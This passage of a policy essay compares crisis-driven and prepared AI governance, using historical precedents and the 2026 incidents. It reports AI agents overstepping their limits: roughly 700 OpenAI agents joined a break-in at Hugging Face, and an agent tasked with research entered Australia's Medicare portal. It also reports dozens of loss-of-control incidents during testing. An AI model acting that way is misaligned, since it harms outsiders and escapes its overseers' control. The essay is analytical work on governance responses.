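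They could report everything that either country's law covers, or only what both cover. Suppose ten serious incidents occur in a year. American law covers six, Chinese law covers five, and three fall under both. The broad rule would produce

6 + 5 − 3 = 8 reports,

and the narrow rule only three. Under the narrow rule, every exemption in either country's law can remove incidents from the channel. Under the broad rule, a country that improves its own law also improves the channel. National definitions can therefore remain different without doing much harm, if governments choose the broad rule before their officials get used to the narrow one.

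Numerical limits in national law are harder to adapt to a treaty. The FRONTIER Act would let American officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it, so a treaty with a lower threshold would require another Act of Congress. Legislators could avoid this by copying the clause in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 that cancelled any provision conflicting with a later international agreement.

### What would settle the question

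The best evidence would be two countries accepting each other's test results when doing so has a downside for them. A joint statement about methods would not be enough. A regulator would have to approve a foreign model without repeating the tests, or delay a domestic one because a foreign institute had found a danger.

There is a precedent in medicine, but progress was slow. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to work towards accepting each other's inspections of drug factories. They did not finish recognising each other's agencies for human medicines until 2019, even though they were allies and both had experienced inspectors throughout.

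Testing institutes could start with a blind comparison. Suppose two institutes each judge the same 20 models and each flags ten as dangerous. If they flagged them at random, they would agree on about ten. If they actually agree on 18, they have achieved

(18 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.8,

or 80 per cent of the possible agreement beyond chance. Repeating the exercise each year would show whether national testing is converging. A high score between Britain and the United States would be modest evidence that national institutes can become a treaty's verifiers, and a high score between the United States and China would be much stronger. If scores were high but governments still refused to rely on each other's results, the obstacle would be distrust, not incompatible regulation. The critics of national law would have their clearest case if a government rejected a shared test because its own statute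 required a different one, and its legislature then refused to change the statute.

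## Do crises and changes of government break with earlier choices?

Within weeks of a disaster, a legislature may change a statute that it would refuse to change in an ordinary year, and a new president can cancel policies on the first day that a predecessor spent years building. If this happens often, early choices about AI governance matter less than the previous sections assumed. Political scientists call such a moment a critical juncture, a short period in which several outcomes are possible and the choice made has lasting effects.

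### The argument for a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), the Chatham House paper that doubted the Brussels effect, argues that rapid progress on global governance may become feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction become too serious. Like Leicht, it argues that the US would gain little from a treaty. It adds that China can't accept inspectors who would see confidential model weights, that smaller countries mostly want access to the technology, and that the companies know far more than any regulator. Better summits and clearer principles won't change any of this, because each party is already acting in its own interest.

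A crisis could change what is in governments' interest. It can show every leader at once that their own country is exposed, and it briefly gives a few officials enough authority to act despite the people who normally block decisions. Chatham House thinks the most useful crisis would hurt all the major powers about equally, have an obvious cause, and strike a field such as finance, where people already trust the experts. It doesn't wish for a crisis or expect every crisis to help. If governments can blame a rival, they will probably do that instead of cooperating.

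### The argument for preparation

The opposing view is that governments in a hurry use whatever they already have, so the work done beforehand decides the result. Stix made this point about institutions and legal texts in general. Chesterman and Hall (2026), who served on the UN's advisory body on AI, express a similar worry in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. They want a coalition of willing states to start an international AI agency now, without waiting for the United States and China. The agency would support common standards for testing and incident reporting but would not license models, and it could begin with the existing network of safety institutes. They wrote on 6 July 2026, two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

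The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Chatham House's own case studies suggest that crisis-driven governance works best when it can use existing institutions, experts and monitoring, and the paper recommends drafting agreements in advance. Its example is the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol on hydrofluorocarbons, for which an American-led draft had been ready for years. The two sides still disagree about whether governments will build anything with real power before a crisis frightens them.

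Both arguments fit a simple condition. A reform gets through if

drafting time still needed < time before attention moves on.

Suppose a good law takes 24 months to write and the public stays alarmed for six months after a disaster. Somebody must then have done 18 months of the work before the disaster. The crisis creates the votes to pass a law, but the text comes from that earlier work, so it matters who has a text ready. In 2026 that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, which both published plans for federal legislation in June.

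### Three earlier shocks

| | Thalidomide | Chernobyl | Financial crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | News report of 15 July 1962 | Explosion of 26 April 1986 | Failure of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 |
| Response | US drug law, 10 October 1962 | Two conventions, 26 September 1986 | Financial Stability Board, 2 April 2009 |
| Time taken | 87 days | 153 days | 199 days |
| What existed | A drug regulator, a 1938 law and a pending bill | The IAEA and its voluntary guidelines | The Financial Stability Forum and the G20 |
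| What was new | Companies had to prove that a drug works | A binding duty to warn other countries | More members and a wider mandate |
| What was missing | Controls on prices and patents | Binding safety standards for reactors | Power to bind members |

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. It never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, and in April 1961 he introduced a bill aimed mainly at high prices. His colleagues had stripped out much of it by the time the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's story. Congress then revived the bill and passed it unanimously.

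The law's best-known requirement, proof that a drug works, came from Kefauver's bill and would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. Other clauses did respond to the disaster. The manufacturer had given the pills to about 20,000 Americans as an experiment, often with little record-keeping. The new law tightened the rules for trials and required patients' consent, with some exceptions. Congress also ended the system that let a drug go on sale unless the FDA objected within a fixed period.

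West Germany had far more victims than the United States but no comparable regulator or bill, and it did not adopt a full system of drug approval until 1976. If the size of the harm decided the response, West Germany would have acted first. The comparison is imperfect, since the German courts and the manufacturer also took years to settle who was responsible, but it is the best evidence in these three cases that preparation matters.

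Chernobyl better supports the other side. The Soviet government told its neighbours nothing until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. The IAEA had already published guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985, but no government had to follow them. In May 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international system of prompt warning. Government experts met in July and finished drafts of conventions on both subjects in under four weeks. Much of the substance came from the guidelines, but governments accepted a legal duty only because of the accident.

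Within five months of the 1986 nuclear disaster, governments agreed on a narrow duty to report accidents. A state must report an accident if the radiation could affect another state's safety, but it need not report accidents with nuclear weapons. Governments took eight years, until 1994, to adopt a binding convention on the safety of power plants, and even that relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. For AI, the American and Chinese governments have also started with an incident channel.

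The Financial Stability Board was the least novel of the three responses. Its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, was founded in 1999 after the Asian financial crisis and consisted mainly of rich countries. In April 2009 the G20's leaders renamed it, admitted the remaining G20 members and gave it a stronger mandate to watch for risks and coordinate regulators. Its recommendations are still not legally binding. Mahoney and Thelen would call this conversion, with some layering.

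The same crisis did produce a new authority inside the United States, but more slowly. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed. But the law professor Elizabeth Warren had already proposed such an agency in a 2007 article, and the bureau took over powers that several older agencies held.

These cases favour both arguments because something got done in each. Covid-19 shows that a severe crisis and an existing institution are not enough together if governments don't trust the institution or each other. Governments already had a global health agency and binding rules on reporting outbreaks, and more than seven million people died by the official count. Yet they took until May 2025, over five years after the World Health Organization declared an emergency, to adopt a pandemic agreement, and they left a central part of it for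 later negotiation. Countries had blamed one another and competed for vaccines.

### California uses old law

The AI incidents of 2026 were much smaller than these disasters, and nobody is known to have died in them. But they are the first chance to see which measures governments use when AI agents attack outsiders.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's allegation that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets. The state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

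California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th and sued on 16 November. He relied on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance that long predate AI agents. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

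The state is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation apiece, the bill would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which OpenAI would hardly notice. Courts can count each misleading communication separately, so the real figure might be much higher. But the more important request is for an order that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. A judge could in effect write safety rules for one company, including for models it has not released, without any new statute.

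California counties have stretched public nuisance law this far before. They used it against former makers of lead paint and obtained a $305 million settlement in 2019, after nearly two decades in court. In 2021, however, Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply that state's nuisance law to an opioid manufacturer. Bonta could invoke old law quickly, but it may be slow to produce a result, and a ruling would bind only OpenAI.

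Other governments also began by using powers they already had. The European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic under the AI Act, and the US Commerce Department had turned to export controls in June, before the break-in. The FRONTIER Act appeared in Congress two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill is too long to have been written in two days, so the incident can at most have helped an existing draft.

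The US–China incident channel also uses existing offices. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, describes it as little more than an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng, with no standing technical staff. Yang thinks people are wrong to copy the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis, because a few states hold nuclear weapons in known places, whereas AI models spread through markets and across borders. This objection is a good one for openly published models but weaker for the July incident, which began inside one identifiable company.

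### Australia seeks new powers

Australia has gone furthest towards creating a new authority. An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending entered the Medicare statistics portal on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages released in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the breach. On 10 September, 29 days later, it wrote to the agency responsible at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff opened the message the next day. The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard only after nine days.

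Ministers want a rule requiring rapid notice. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) says new Australian law gives firms that suffer an intrusion 72 hours from discovery to give notice. Under the same limit, OpenAI would have had to write by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The limit would not have shortened the first 54 days of the delay, when OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. A duty to monitor agents would have addressed that longer period.

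The official review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in timing and method. It also found that the government's procedures worked for malicious attacks but could not identify and respond to an incident in which nobody meant any harm. This counts against the view that existing institutions will cope. Australia had a cyber coordinator and a safety institute, but the message reached neither for over a week.

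On 10 November the Australian government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. It could penalise companies that break mandatory safety duties, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The existing AI Safety Institute would assess the models. The review also suggested making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent harm by an AI model if the company didn't take reasonable steps. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether OpenAI's Medicare breach broke any Australian law, which is one reason for changing the criminal law.

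The breach probably made Australia's planned AI law stricter and gave it a regulator, but it did not create the plan. In April the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) said that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. But The Straits Times reports that ministers were discussing tighter rules before they learned of the breach, and were preparing AI-specific laws for 2027. Australia has also created specialist regulators before, such as the online safety commissioner it appointed in 2015. The new powers have no legal force until parliament passes the law.

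### What survived a change of government

A crisis can also lead a government to create an authority that the next government dislikes. In February 2025 the Trump administration told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, then in its fourteenth year, to stop most of its work. Early choices on AI made since 2023 have faced similar tests.

| Early choice | Change it faced | Result | What remained |
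|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | President Trump took office, January 2025 | Reversed | The 10^26 threshold in state laws, and chief AI officers in federal agencies |
| US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | The same | Converted | Testing agreements with developers, under the name CAISI |
| UK AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Labour took office, July 2024 | Kept | The testing work, with a new name and narrower remit |
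| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, January 2023 | President Trump took office, January 2025 | Kept | A voluntary guide, with orders to revise it |
| Safety agenda of the Bletchley summit, November 2023 | New hosts and new governments | Weakened | The International AI Safety Report and the institutes' network |

The British institute easily survived the change of government. Labour came to power wanting to regulate the most powerful models and had no reason to close a body that tested them. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work. Labour has not passed the law it promised, so the institute continues without the regulation it was meant to support.

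Congress passed a law, in effect from January 2021, that required NIST, the US standards agency, to write a framework advising organisations on how to find, measure and manage the risks of AI. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but did not tell it to withdraw the document. Texas gave companies a legal defence if they follow NIST's guidance, including its companion guide for generative AI. A president who tried to abolish the framework would now upset some companies and Texas's Republican government.

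The summits had no such supporters. About 150 people came to Bletchley to discuss the dangers of frontier models. Indian officials expected 250,000 at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted that such a crowded event would not reach a meaningful governance agreement. The host sets each summit's theme, so the focus could move away from safety without anyone formally abandoning that agenda.

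### The order and the institute

The Biden administration announced the 2023 order and the American institute within two days of each other and gave the Commerce Department a large part in both. Neither had a statute of its own. The next president revoked the order at once but kept the institute. The three conditions for path dependence help explain the difference.

Both choices meet the first condition, because Biden had alternatives. He could have pressed Congress for a statute, though he probably would not have got one, and he could have given the testing to the national laboratories or an intelligence agency. Both choices plausibly meet the second condition as well. The White House wanted something to show at the Bletchley summit, and without the summit it might have waited or put the testers elsewhere.

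The order fails the third condition because nothing kept it in place after its first sponsor left. When Trump took office, the Commerce Department had proposed the detailed rule for regular reports but had not finalized it. Developers had few practices that depended on the rule and no reason to defend it. The 10^26 threshold outlived the order only because states had copied it.

The US AI Safety Institute survived the change of government in 2025. By August 2024 it had agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that October a group of companies and non-profits asked Congress to make it permanent. It nearly lost much of its staff in early 2025, when the new administration planned cuts at NIST. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented the change as a break with regulation. Its new tasks included testing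 foreign models and resisting burdensome foreign rules, but it kept its agreements and continued to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The institute kept its testers even after its original sponsor lost power and the next administration rejected the language of AI safety. This is better evidence of path dependence than the compute threshold. It isn't conclusive, because the new administration had its own reason to want testers: comparing Chinese models with American ones. CAISI also isn't locked in. When Mythos alarmed the White House in 2026, the president gave the leading role to the NSA, and moving the work seems to have been easy.

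That episode suggests that elections do not simply undo earlier choices. In January 2025 the president cancelled an order that required developers to report their safety tests to the government. Seventeen months later he signed one that invites them to hand over the models themselves before release. The danger posed by a powerful new model led him to revive a stronger version of the policy he had rejected, but through a different agency and without making it compulsory.

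### What would settle the question

The next large incident will help show whether crises break with earlier choices only if people decide beforehand what would count as a new authority. A reasonable definition is a power that no official held before the incident, that a legislature or treaty has created, and that somebody has used within two years. Australia's regulator would qualify once it had penalised a company or checked a model under the new law. Even a strict Californian court order against OpenAI would not qualify, because the court already had the power to issue it.

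Researchers should then compare the final text with drafts from before the incident. If most of its duties come from those drafts, as with the drug law of 1962, the content was mainly the result of preparation. Chatham House's argument for a crisis would be much stronger if governments accepted something they had all refused to draft, such as foreign inspectors in American and Chinese laboratories.

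Comparing countries would help more than studying one. A single AI model can harm people in several countries on the same day, so countries with different institutions would face the same shock. If countries that already have a testing body, a regulator and a draft law respond within months, while equally harmed countries take years, as West Germany did after thalidomide, the case for preparing would be very strong. If the unprepared countries act just as fast and their new rules survive the next election, early choices matter less than most supporters of the five routes believe.
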